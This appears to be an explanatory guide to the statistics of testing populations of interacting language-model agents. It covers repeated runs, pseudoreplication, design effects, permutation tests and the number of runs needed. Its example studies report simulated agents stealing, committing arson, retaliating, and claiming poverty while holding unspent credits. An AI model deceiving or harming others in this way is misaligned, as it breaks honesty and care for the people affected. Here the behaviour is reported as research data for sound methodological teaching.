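# Testing populations of interacting AI agents with many repeated runs

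## Why one run of an agent population is not enough

A population of AI agents is a group of programs that each choose their own actions, and whose actions change the situation the others face. Researchers test one by running it many times, under the same conditions and varied ones, and studying the spread of results. They need many runs because small chance events can grow as agents react to one another, so the same setup may end in cooperation one time and collapse the next. A single run shows only one of those outcomes.

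Most agents in this field are language-model agents. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), a proposed standard for documenting agent simulations, describes how such an agent acts. Software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a persona (the text that tells the agent who it is and how it tends to act), part of the agent's history, a description of its surroundings and an instruction about the answer's format. The model samples a reply, and the software reads an action from it, such as a vote or a payment. If the software finds no valid action, it may prompt the model again.

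One agent affects another by changing what goes into the other's next prompt. A message does this directly, and so does a visible choice such as a public vote. A shared resource does it indirectly, since whatever one agent takes is no longer available to the others. Memory makes the effect last, because an agent with a theft in its stored history will still have that record in prompts the software assembles days later. These effects also occur outside simulations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites produced so much traffic that they accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

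### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town they built at the startup Emergence AI. Its ten agents each have a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator. They act through more than 120 tools, which are software functions for actions such as walking to the library, sending a message, voting on a law, stealing credits or setting fire to a building. Agents constantly lose energy, must spend credits to recharge, and die if their energy reaches zero.

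The team set up five copies of the town with the same roles, rules, starting resources, weather and news, and changed only the language models behind the agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The team planned to run each town for 15 days. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's post *Emergence World*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
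|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | none (all dead in about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | none (all dead within 7 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 |

Journalists read this as a ranking of the models. The headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude "the safest" and did not mention repeated runs. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* called Claude the "star student".

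Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and that they report one "representative run" per town. They say that specific figures varied between runs, but the broad character of each town stayed the same. They title their first limitation "Single-run claims, not model rankings". They released logs only for the representative runs, so an outsider cannot work out how large the variation was.

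The published figures for the mixed town disagree. The company's post reports 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 explicit violations. The figures may come from different runs or different counting rules. Either way, readers should not treat such a figure as a fixed property of the models.

A *configuration* is one setting of everything the tester chooses, namely the models, prompts, number of agents, rules and numerical parameters. The Claude town and the Grok town are two configurations. A *run* is one history of the whole population under one configuration, from start to finish, and an *outcome* is a quantity the tester measures on a run, such as the number of crimes. *Replicates* are independent runs of the same configuration. The *ensemble* is all the runs, across replicates and configurations. The Emergence World team made an ensemble of five configurations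 with an unstated number of replicates, and published one replicate of each.

Replicates usually differ in their *seed*, the number that starts a random number generator. The generator is deterministic, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains, so it repeats the same draws unless the seed changes.

### Where chance enters

The model's output is the most obvious source of chance. Each reply is sampled at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Emergence World used each vendor's default temperature.

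Results also depend on the order of turns, since the agent that acts first may take the last credit, and on which agents meet. Many simulations pair agents at random, and some randomize much more. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), each new seed also changes the tasks, the way facts are spread among the agents, and the structure of the network or game. Two teams that both report "five seeds" may therefore have varied different things.

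Outside data adds variation that a random seed does not control. The agents in Emergence World had access to New York's weather, news feeds and the internet. The five towns followed the same weather and news schedules, but a repeat run started a month later would get different news unless someone had recorded the original feed and replayed it. Akkil and colleagues note that a tester can switch these signals off.

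Runs can also differ because providers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the model's output. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that a rerun with the same seed can therefore still differ when using vLLM, a program for serving models.

Interaction can amplify these differences over a run instead of cancelling them out. *Path dependence* means that early chance events have a lasting effect on where a run ends up. It arises from feedback, in which other agents see an early choice and react to it, and their reactions make the next similar choice more likely. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that, in nearly every model it covers, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted the options' later popularity better than their intrinsic appeal did.

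The log of the Grok town shows what such feedback can look like. On the first day, the agent Blackbox punched the agent Anchor, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. By the end of the day, five of the ten agents had committed violations, and the chains of retaliation continued until the town died out. A reader cannot tell from this log alone whether the town would have stayed calm without the first punch. More runs of the same configuration could help answer this, because in some of them the punch might come later or not at all.

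*Emergent behaviour* is a pattern in the population that nobody instructed any agent to produce and that tests of single agents do not show. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) gives the example of a flock of starlings, which moves like one body although each bird only responds to its neighbours. Emergence World has a possible example on a small scale. The agent Kade, running on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, an agent running on Gemini burned Kade's home twice, and Kade threatened the arsonist and then stole from it twice. A test of Kade alone would not have shown this response, because no other agent would have been there to burn its home.

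*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a tester can predict a population's behaviour by describing a social situation to a model, querying it as often as necessary, and measuring the responses. Where this works, it saves runs, but testers still need full runs to check the prediction. If a population can settle in either of two states, even a tester who knows the odds well can't tell which state a given run will reach.

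### What one run per model can support

Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published naming game in which 24 agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of two letters, M or Q. A match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50. Over repeated rounds, the population comes to agree on one letter. When the team ran its baseline configuration with 20 seeds, 7 populations settled on M and 13 on Q.

Anyone who ran this game once would have reported that the agents settle on Q, or that they settle on M, and the agreement of 24 agents would have seemed to support either conclusion. Testing the model alone would not have settled the question, because it chose M 68% of the time with an empty memory, yet most populations ended on Q. Downes and colleagues attribute this mismatch to chance, since 20 runs are compatible with the true share of populations that settle on M being anywhere from 18% to 57%.

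A single run is even less reliable for comparing two conditions. When the team reworded the prompt so that the model answered as a player instead of an outside observer, all 20 populations settled on M. With one run of each wording, a tester would have had a 35% chance of seeing M both times and concluding that the wording made no difference.

The problem has a simple form. Write the outcome of a run as *y* = *μ* + *e*, where *μ* is the average outcome of the configuration over all the runs it could produce and *e* is the deviation of this particular run. For two models A and B with one run each,

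*y*_A − *y*_B = (*μ*_A − *μ*_B) + (*e*_A − *e*_B).

The tester wants to know *μ*_A − *μ*_B, the average difference between the models, but observes the sum of that difference and *e*_A − *e*_B, which is due to luck. The two can't be separated with only one run of each model. The sample variance, the standard estimate of spread, can't be computed from a single run because its formula divides by the number of runs minus one, which would be zero.

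Agents that influence one another are not independent observations, so one run with ten agents cannot replace ten runs. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday behaviour, calculates its error bars by resampling ten simulated people. The paper acknowledges that these error bars leave out variation between runs.

The five towns show that certain outcomes are possible. For example, one run is enough to prove that ten agents on Grok 4.1 Fast can die out in about four days under these rules. Researchers can also use the log to form hypotheses about how this happened, which they can check in later tests.

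Evidence that something does *not* happen is much weaker. If crime broke out in nine of every ten runs of the Claude town, a tester who ran it once would still have a one-in-ten chance of seeing no crime. Suppose "several" meant five runs and all five were crime-free (the paper states neither). A configuration with a 45% chance of crime per run would still produce five crime-free runs about one time in twenty.

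The choice of model probably did affect public order. The gap between 0 and 683 crimes is very large, and the people who saw the unpublished runs write that each town kept its broad character. But the evidence does not support a finer ranking of the models. Gemini's 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's 183 in about four days are both roughly 46 a day, so Gemini looks worse mainly because its agents lived longer.

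The ranking also depends on which outcome is compared. When Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against the credit ledger, the town with no crimes had the most confirmed fraud. It had 18 cases, mostly of agents that claimed to be poor while holding unspent credits, compared with 7 in the mixed town and fewer elsewhere. The team also chose cheaper versions of all four models to save money, so a headline about "Claude" or "Grok" is broader than what the study tested.

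Emergence AI says it draws no causal conclusions about the models, but its post offers general lessons, including that agent societies hit tipping points instead of decaying gradually. That may be right, but one published run per town can only suggest it. It would take many repeated runs to distinguish a tipping point from bad luck.

### Where the method comes from

Repeating a random process to learn how its results are distributed is an old idea. Monte Carlo simulation, which mathematicians and physicists at Los Alamos developed in the 1940s, generates many random cases on a computer and records how often each result comes up. The use of simulated populations comes from agent-based modelling, in which many individual agents follow rules or make choices, and their interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. Larooij and Törnberg trace its use in social science to Thomas Schelling's models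 of segregation in the early 1970s. They also note that such models are often chaotic, so a slight change in the starting conditions can lead to a very different result.

Researchers who added language models to these simulations did not always keep the practice of repeating runs. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies in 2025 and found that most relied on a single run, which they compared to drawing conclusions from a single case study. Researchers skipped repeat runs in large part because language models were expensive.

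Practice has since improved, but unevenly. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) covers 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with identical parameters and different seeds, and describes the variation between runs instead of averaging it away. Averaging can be misleading because if a resource survives intact in half of the runs and vanishes in the other half, the average is a half-full resource, which occurs in none of them. Yet when Downes and colleagues coded 28 simulation papers from 2023 to 2026, they could not determine the number of replicates in 37% of cases.

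### An invented example: fifty agents and one lake

This example and its numbers are invented. Fifty language-model agents fish from one lake for 100 rounds. In each round, the agents act in random order, and each takes some number of units up to a cap. The remaining stock *R* then grows by *r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/1,000), where *r* is the regrowth rate and 1,000 units is the most the lake can hold. A tester can adjust eight inputs.

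| Input | Standard value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Regrowth rate *r* | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Starting stock (units) | 1,000 | 400 to 1,000 |
| Cap on one agent's take per round (units) | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Share of agents with a selfish persona | 20% | 0 to 100% |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| Past rounds in each agent's memory | 5 | 1 to 20 |
| Other agents whose take each agent can see | 10 | 0 to 49 |
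| Messages each agent may send per round | 1 | 0 to 3 |

The model, the wording of the prompts and the number of agents stay fixed unless a test is about them. The seed sets the order of turns and which other agents each agent can see. The model's sampling is also random, and the seed may or may not control it. With one model call per agent per round, a full run takes 5,000 calls.

The tester records the final stock after round 100 and whether the resource collapses. It collapses if the stock falls below 50 units at the end of any round. Fishing then stops, and the tester records a final stock of zero.

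At the standard regrowth rate, the lake can replace at most 75 units a round, or 1.5 per agent. The stock levels off near 840 units if every agent takes one unit a round, but collapses in round 24 if every agent takes two. If agents take about 1.5 units on average, the stock could last or collapse, and a few large catches in the opening rounds, each seen by ten other agents, may be enough to determine which happens.

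## What counts as one independent observation

Ten runs of the lake with fifty agents each produce 500 records of how much an agent caught. For questions about the configuration, these count as ten independent observations, one per run. The agents in a run share a lake, so if it collapses in round 24, all fifty stop catching fish. Treating the 500 records as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

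Statisticians call the mistake of counting all 500 *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a simulated network, which are a single unit observed a million times. Its rule is to count at the level where the experimenter independently redraws the conditions. In a simulation, the experimenter usually does this by changing the seed, so each run counts as one observation.

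*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) sets three conditions for a genuine replicate. The experimenter must assign each unit to its condition independently, apply the treatment to each unit independently, and keep the units from influencing one another. Agents in the same run fail all three. Lowering the catch limit, for example, changes it for all fifty agents at once, and the agents then react to each other for 100 rounds. The paper compares units that influence one another to students who copy from each other when the examiner leaves the room. Their scores become more alike, so the spread among students makes the average look more precise than it is. If the weaker students copy from the stronger ones, the average also rises.

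Naming games are an extreme case, because once a population agrees on a name, all its members give the same answer. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), 24 of 40 populations choosing between the names F and J settled on F. Each population had 24 agents, so a tester who counted agents would have 576 choices of F against 384 of J, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than once in a billion tries. A tester who counted populations would have 24 against 16, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. The paper lists F and J among the pairs that show a collective bias, but the 24 to 16 split is weak evidence of one. For each of the other three pairs it reports, all 40 populations settled on the same name, which is strong evidence by either count.

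Separate runs are not necessarily independent either. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had a single agent read a simulated news feed and then rate statements, and reran each feed three times. The three sets of ratings were practically identical, even at a high sampling temperature, so the reruns added almost no information, while new feeds did add some. Similarly, ten lake runs that all use the same fixed pattern of who sees whom provide evidence only about that pattern.

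### Eight copies of one model

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests what interaction does to agents that start out as exact copies. Each run has eight agents with the same model (Alibaba's Qwen3-122B-FP8), the same standing instructions and the same sampling settings. The agents must divide a budget among five areas. The budget is a $10 million community grant in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million for adapting a company's workforce to AI in the Riverton scenario.

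In most conditions each agent also receives one of two private briefs, documents whose data favour certain areas. Half the agents get each brief. When the agents interact, there are 30 rounds, each with four conversations between pairs. The population is split into two groups that never talk to each other.

Before and after, every agent fills in the BFI-10, a ten-question personality questionnaire answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions have nothing to do with budgets. For each agent, the team adds up the absolute changes in the five personality traits,

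*d* = Σ |score after − score before|,

and then averages *d* over the eight agents, which leaves one number per run. The table gives the average of those numbers in five conditions.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation without briefs | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
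| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Even agents that received no brief and talked to nobody drifted by about one point, because the model samples its questionnaire answers at random. The effect of conversation is therefore the difference in drift between conditions. With the briefs held fixed, 30 rounds of conversation raised the drift by 0.917 in Greenfield (*p* = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (*p* = 0.0039). That is about 0.18 points per trait, which is small on a five-point scale but consistent. Random sampling of the answers does not explain this difference, because it grew to 1.227 and 1.094 when Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, where agents that had briefs but no conversation gave identical answers before and after.

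Agents in the solo condition had the same briefs, kind of memory and number of model calls as the talking agents, but used the calls for private reasoning about the budget. Their drift exceeded the briefs-only level by 0.688 (*p* = 0.0159) and 0.713 (*p* = 0.0079) in the two scenarios, about three quarters of the full effect. Conversation added a further 0.230 (*p* = 0.143) and 0.200 (*p* = 0.392). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a long history of generated text changes how these agents answer unrelated questions. Conversation may add to the change, since the difference is positive in both scenarios, but these runs do not establish that it does. The comparison is also imperfect because the team could equalise the number of calls but not the amount of text.

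A shift in the average can't establish the title's claim about independence. Fifty people who each catch a cold alone at home all get worse without affecting one another. If the agents in a run did affect one another, they would be more alike than agents from different runs. The usual measure of this is the *intraclass correlation* (ρ), the share of the total variance that lies between runs. The team estimated ρ at −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton for the talking agents, and at 0.129 and 0.043 for the agents with briefs only. The correlation was therefore higher without interaction in both scenarios. Estimates from five to eight runs are rough, but these give no sign that conversation made the agents' drift more alike.

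Other measurements in the same runs do suggest dependence. Every five rounds, the team asked the agents about their beliefs and compared the wording of the answers. In Greenfield, the extra overlap between members of the same group rose from 0.059 to 0.087 over the conversations, while for the solo agents it stayed near 0.025. Some of this is vocabulary picked up in conversation. Still, agents can be close to independent on one outcome and clearly dependent on another, and a tester seldom knows in advance which outcomes will be dependent. The team's advice to treat each interacting population as one replicate is therefore worth following, both for this reason and because of the way testers assign configurations.

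For a claim about language models in general, each model is one observation, so a thousand runs of Qwen still count as one. Zheng and colleagues ran five other models and found that the effect of conversation, averaged over the two scenarios, was positive in all five. A fair coin would come up heads five times out of five with probability 1/32, which is the *p* = 0.031 they report. The effect ranged from 0.09 to 3.1, so its direction seems to generalise better than its size.

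### How much information fifty agents carry

The intraclass correlation makes it possible to calculate what the extra agents are worth. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the definition as

ρ = variance between runs / (variance between runs + variance within runs).

(The paper's own clusters are texts by the same writer, but the formula is the same.) Let σ² be the total variance of one agent's outcome and *k* the number of agents in a run. The variance of a run's average contains *k* terms for the agents' own variances and *k*(*k* − 1) terms for pairs of agents, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the sum by *k*² gives

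variance of a run's average = (σ²/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

For independent agents the variance would be σ²/*k*. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of agents by it gives the effective number of observations. If ten lake runs have 50 agents each and ρ = 0.2 for each agent's total catch, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 records amount to 500/10.8, or about 46, effective observations. An error bar calculated as if all 500 were independent should be about 3.3 times as wide, because the correct width grows with the square root of the design effect.

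| ρ | Design effect | Effective observations in 10 runs of 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 145 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |

Adding agents to each run soon stops helping. Increasing the number of agents in each of the ten runs from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective number of observations only from 46 to just under 50. The limit is 50, the number of runs divided by ρ. Doubling the number of runs to 20, with 50 agents each, raises the effective number to 93. A population of 1,000 may also behave differently from a population of 50, so adding agents may change the configuration being tested as well as the sample size.

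Correlations around 0.2 occur in practice. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), language models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times, and the correlation within a prompt was 0.258. The 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Bouleimen's team found that 25.3% of the variance in ratings lay between simulation contexts. The agents did not interact in either study, so a shared prompt or a shared feed is enough to produce correlations of this size.

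Ignoring the correlation does not always change the conclusion. *The impact of co-housing on murine aging studies* re-examines experiments on mice that shared cages. None of the original publications had accounted for this sharing, and doing so usually made no practical difference. But ignoring the correlation can also greatly increase false positives. Lazic cites a calculation for two groups of ten observations with a correlation of 0.30 within each group, where the false positive rate is 37% instead of the intended 5%.

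The simplest protection is to reduce each run to one number and analyse those numbers, so the tester doesn't have to estimate ρ. The number can be an average, a slope over time or a maximum. A *hierarchical model*, a regression with separate terms for variation between runs and within them, keeps the agents' individual records and often gives the same answer, as Lazic and colleagues note. Neither method can make up for having too few runs.

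### Comparing two conditions by relabelling runs

Once each run is reduced to a single number, the tester can compare two conditions with a permutation test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tester runs the lake three times with each agent seeing the catches of ten others, and three times with each seeing those of all 49. The final stocks are 640, 610 and 580 units in the first condition and 340, 210 and 0 in the second. The averages are 610 and 183, a difference of 427.

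If visibility made no difference, any three of the six runs could just as well have been labelled "ten" and the other three "49". There are 20 ways to choose the first three. The tester calculates the difference in averages for each and counts how many are at least as large as 427 in either direction. Only the real labelling and the one that swaps the two conditions meet this threshold, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

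The two groups of runs do not overlap, and even a wider gap between them would leave two of the 20 labellings at least as extreme as the observed one. A permutation test of three runs against three therefore cannot give a two-sided *p* below 0.10, however strong the effect is.

| Runs per condition | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
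| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |

These floors only show when a test cannot succeed. Detecting an effect of a given size usually takes more runs.

The *p*-values for conversation in the experiment with copied agents come from the same procedure. Eight runs against five allow 1,287 labellings, and no labelling has a mirror image because the groups differ in size. In Greenfield, every run with conversation drifted more than every run with briefs only, so only the real labelling gives a difference as large as the one observed, and *p* is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, one run with conversation tied with a briefs-only run, so five labellings give a difference at least as large as the one observed, and *p* is 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

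With many runs, there are too many labellings to list, so the tester draws a random selection. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the *p*-value should then be (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of different relabellings drawn and *b* is the number that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The common shortcut *b*/*m* can be zero, which is impossible for a true *p*-value.

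The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which suits outcomes such as a final stock that is either high or zero, but it assumes that the units it shuffles are independent. Shuffling 300 agents instead of six runs would bring back the error the test is supposed to avoid. In genetics, Phipson and Smyth similarly recommend shuffling samples and not genes, because genes are usually not independent. A small *p* means only that the two conditions have different distributions. Their averages may be close while one is far more variable.

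### Choosing outcomes before the runs

A tester who treats each run as one observation can still study the individual agents, the network of contacts between them and the population as a whole. This only requires a rule that turns each run into one number, and such rules exist for all three.

| Level | Question about the lake | Number for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | How many agents overfish? | Share of agents that take more than 1.5 units a round on average |
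| Network | Do agents copy what they see? | Correlation between an agent's take and the average take it saw one round earlier |
| Population | Does the resource last? | Final stock, or whether the lake collapses |

Testers also need to decide how to calculate each measure before they see the results. If a lake collapses in round 24 of 100, the share of overfishing agents depends on whether the tester averages over those 24 rounds or counts the other 76 as zeros. A tester who decides this after seeing the results can pick, perhaps without noticing, the version that gives the more interesting answer.

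Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, show that the choice of outcome measure can determine whether a study finds an effect. They simulated 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation, made 30 runs per condition and used the run as the unit of analysis. They varied which agents held the best-connected positions in the network, and measured echo chambers by assortativity, the tendency of agents to interact with others of similar views, and by the share of interactions within the same camp. Assortativity did not differ significantly between the conditions. The share of interactions within a camp did, and ranged from 0.690 when opponents of regulation held those positions to 0.759 when supporters did.

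Ye and colleagues also warn that a stable pattern in the population can hide instability at lower levels. Every run may end with two opposed camps, even though many agents join different camps from one run to the next. Supporting a claim about why the camps form therefore also requires measuring an outcome at the agent or network level.

Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false finding. If a tester runs *m* independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects exist, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Outcomes from the same run are usually related, which changes these figures but does not remove the problem.

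The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each would need a *p* below 0.005, but the smallest *p* that five runs per condition can produce is 0.0079. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) makes the same point about comparing four observations with four others, where the standard test can't detect anything at a threshold of 0.01.

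A less wasteful method builds the correction into the permutation test. For every relabelling, the tester puts the differences on a common scale and records the largest one across all outcomes, then compares the real differences with these recorded values. Each run's outcomes stay together during relabelling, so the method accounts for how they are related. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals* (2021) tests such corrections on simulated medical trials that treat whole groups of people. With only seven groups per arm, the usual formulas are likely to give biased standard errors, whereas permutation methods remain exact.

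It takes even less effort to name one main outcome in writing before making the runs and treat the rest as leads for later tests. Zheng and colleagues named the personality questionnaire as their main outcome in the paper, but did not register that choice beforehand. They also measured conformity and consistency of wording, and in Greenfield neither differed between the conversation and briefs-only conditions. Even if they chose the questionnaire because it showed a difference, both of their main results would remain significant after correcting for three measures in two scenarios, which sets the threshold at 0.0083.

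### How the error shows in published studies

A sample size equal to the number of runs times the number of agents is the clearest sign that a study has counted each agent as an independent observation. *An Agent-Based Simulation of Regularity-Driven Student Attrition* (2025) describes 100 runs of 1,343 simulated students as 134,300 observations that provide statistical power. The chance events it lists, such as exam results and withdrawals, happen to each student separately, so counting this way may do little harm there, but it would be a serious mistake for agents that talk to each other.

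Sometimes readers can find the sample size only from the *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread. Lazic gives the example of ten rats in two groups, tested on three days, with a *t*-test reported on 28 degrees of freedom. Ten rats in two groups allow only eight, and the correct *p*-value is 0.069 instead of 0.045. Comparing five runs of the lake simulation with five others also allows eight. If a paper reports 498 for that comparison, it has counted each fishing agent, rather than each run, as an independent observation.

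A *p*-value lower than the number of runs allows is another sign that a test counted agents rather than runs, and it is easy to check. Zheng and colleagues repeated part of their experiment without the software that extracts memories from conversations, using three runs against three. In Greenfield, counting agents gives *p* = 0.00000006, and counting runs gives 0.10. They report both and rely on the second. But one of the three criteria for their main claim still counts agents. It compares agents that had briefs and conversation with agents that had neither. In Riverton, that gives *p* = 0.002, while counting runs gives 0.0545, just above the usual threshold. Their test of whether agents can predict their partners' choices also treats 64 agents from eight runs as 64 observations.

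Error bars can be computed from data within a single run. Zheng and colleagues cite OASIS, a social media simulator for up to a million agents, whose published intervals were calculated by counting posts and comments from one simulated process as separate observations. Like the error bars in *E2SIM*, these intervals leave out the variation between runs.

The error is harder to spot in a regression, because the reader has to notice a missing term. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) covers 2,560 runs of 48 agents. Its analysis of agents' behaviour uses all 122,880 agent records and includes terms for variation between the statements under discussion and between networks, but it lists no term for variation between runs. Its analysis of consensus correctly uses one value per run. The error bars in the agent analysis are likely too narrow, but with so many runs, the larger effects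 would probably remain after a correction.

Readers often can't tell whether a study's observations are independent. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies and found pseudoreplication in 46%, while another 32% gave too little information to judge. A short table of run counts supplies the missing information. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market, lists the number of independent runs or markets behind each family of experiments, from five to 25, and calculates its intervals by resampling whole runs or markets. *SocioVerse2* (2026) includes a similar table for its case studies, with a note that its three economic forecasting cases each used a single run.

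## How many runs to make and how long each should last

The number of runs needed depends on the question. For the invented lake, it takes about 100 runs to estimate the average final stock to within 50 units, about 160 to tell a collapse rate of 20% from one of 40%, and about 300 to be fairly sure of seeing an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs. Each run counts as one observation because the agents within it are not independent. At 5,000 model calls per run, 300 runs take a million more calls than 100, so it is worth calculating the number needed before starting.

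### Estimating an average

The usual way to express how far chance may have shifted the average of a few runs is a 95% confidence interval,

*ȳ* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*,

where *ȳ* is the average of the *n* runs and *s* is their standard deviation. The factor *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution. It is 4.3 for three runs and close to 2 for twenty or more. A tester who wants an interval of ±*h* can set *h* equal to 1.96 × *s*/√*n* and solve for *n*:

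*n* = (1.96 × *s*/*h*)².

Suppose a few pilot runs of the lake give a standard deviation of 250 units. An interval of ±50 units then takes (1.96 × 250/50)², or about 96 runs. An interval of ±25 units takes about 384, because halving the width quadruples the number of runs.

In *Determining the Number of Simulation Runs*, Ritter, Schoelles and colleagues (2011) analyze their program that simulates a person repeatedly subtracting a number from a running total for four minutes. The number of subtractions attempted had a standard deviation of about 3.6 between runs, so estimating the average to within half an attempt takes 199 runs. Researchers who compare such programs with people often make one run per human participant, which here would mean 22 runs and an estimate only to within about 1.5 attempts. Ritter and colleagues see no reason to match the number of runs to the number of participants,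 because a simulated run usually takes far fewer resources than testing a participant.

The same formula works for yes-or-no outcomes such as collapse. If the true collapse rate is *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when *p* is 50%. Estimating a collapse rate to within 10 percentage points therefore takes at most about 96 runs, and to within 5 points at most about 384. For the lake, the collapse rate may also be a better outcome to measure than the average stock, which can look the same whether all the lakes are partly full or some are full and others empty.

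The weak point of the calculation is *s*, which the tester has to guess or estimate from a pilot. With ten pilot runs and a bell-shaped outcome, the true standard deviation could be from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the true number could be half the calculated one or more than three times as large. It makes sense to recalculate as results come in.

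### Detecting a difference between two configurations

Comparing two configurations requires another decision, namely how small a difference the tester wants to be able to detect. If this difference is *δ*, each configuration needs

*n* = 2 × (*s*/*δ*)² × (*t*₁₋α/₂ + *t*₁₋β)²

runs. Here α is the accepted chance of finding a difference where none exists, and β is the accepted chance of missing a true difference of size *δ*. The chance of detecting it, 1 − β, is the *power* of the test. Researchers commonly choose α = 5% and a power of 80%. The two *t* values depend slightly on *n*, so the tester solves the formula by trial and error. It gives about 64 runs per configuration for a difference of half a standard deviation, and 18 for a full one. In the lake, these would be differences of 125 and 250 units.

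For two collapse rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the corresponding formula is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Distinguishing a 20% collapse rate from a 40% one takes 82 runs per configuration, or 820,000 model calls across both. With only 20 runs of each, a tester would miss this difference more than half the time.

A power of 80% means that one in five real differences of the chosen size goes undetected. Ritter and colleagues recommend a power of 90% when runs take many resources and 99% when they take few. According to their tables, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 88 runs per configuration at 90% power and 142 at 99%. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes 545 and 882.

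### The dispute over significance tests

To see how often researchers make enough runs, Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, reviewed 75 experiments in 69 articles from 2010 to 2013, mostly from two simulation journals. They judged that 42 experiments had too little statistical power, 10 had too much and 4 had about the right amount. They could not calculate the power of the other 19 from the published information. Only one article had used a power calculation to choose its number of runs.

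They argue that simulations should meet a higher standard than experiments on people, because the researcher controls the whole artificial world and can usually add runs. They propose a power of 95% at a significance level of 1%, and give an approximate formula for the number of runs per configuration:

*n* ≈ 14.091 × *J*^(−0.640) × *ES*^(−1.986).

*J* is the number of configurations, and *ES* is the effect size, which measures how far apart the configurations' averages are relative to the spread between runs. With two configurations, *ES* is half the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (*ES* = 0.25) then takes about 142 runs per configuration instead of 64, and detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (*ES* = 0.1) takes about 875. For the lake, detecting the smaller difference would take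 1,750 runs in total and almost nine million model calls.

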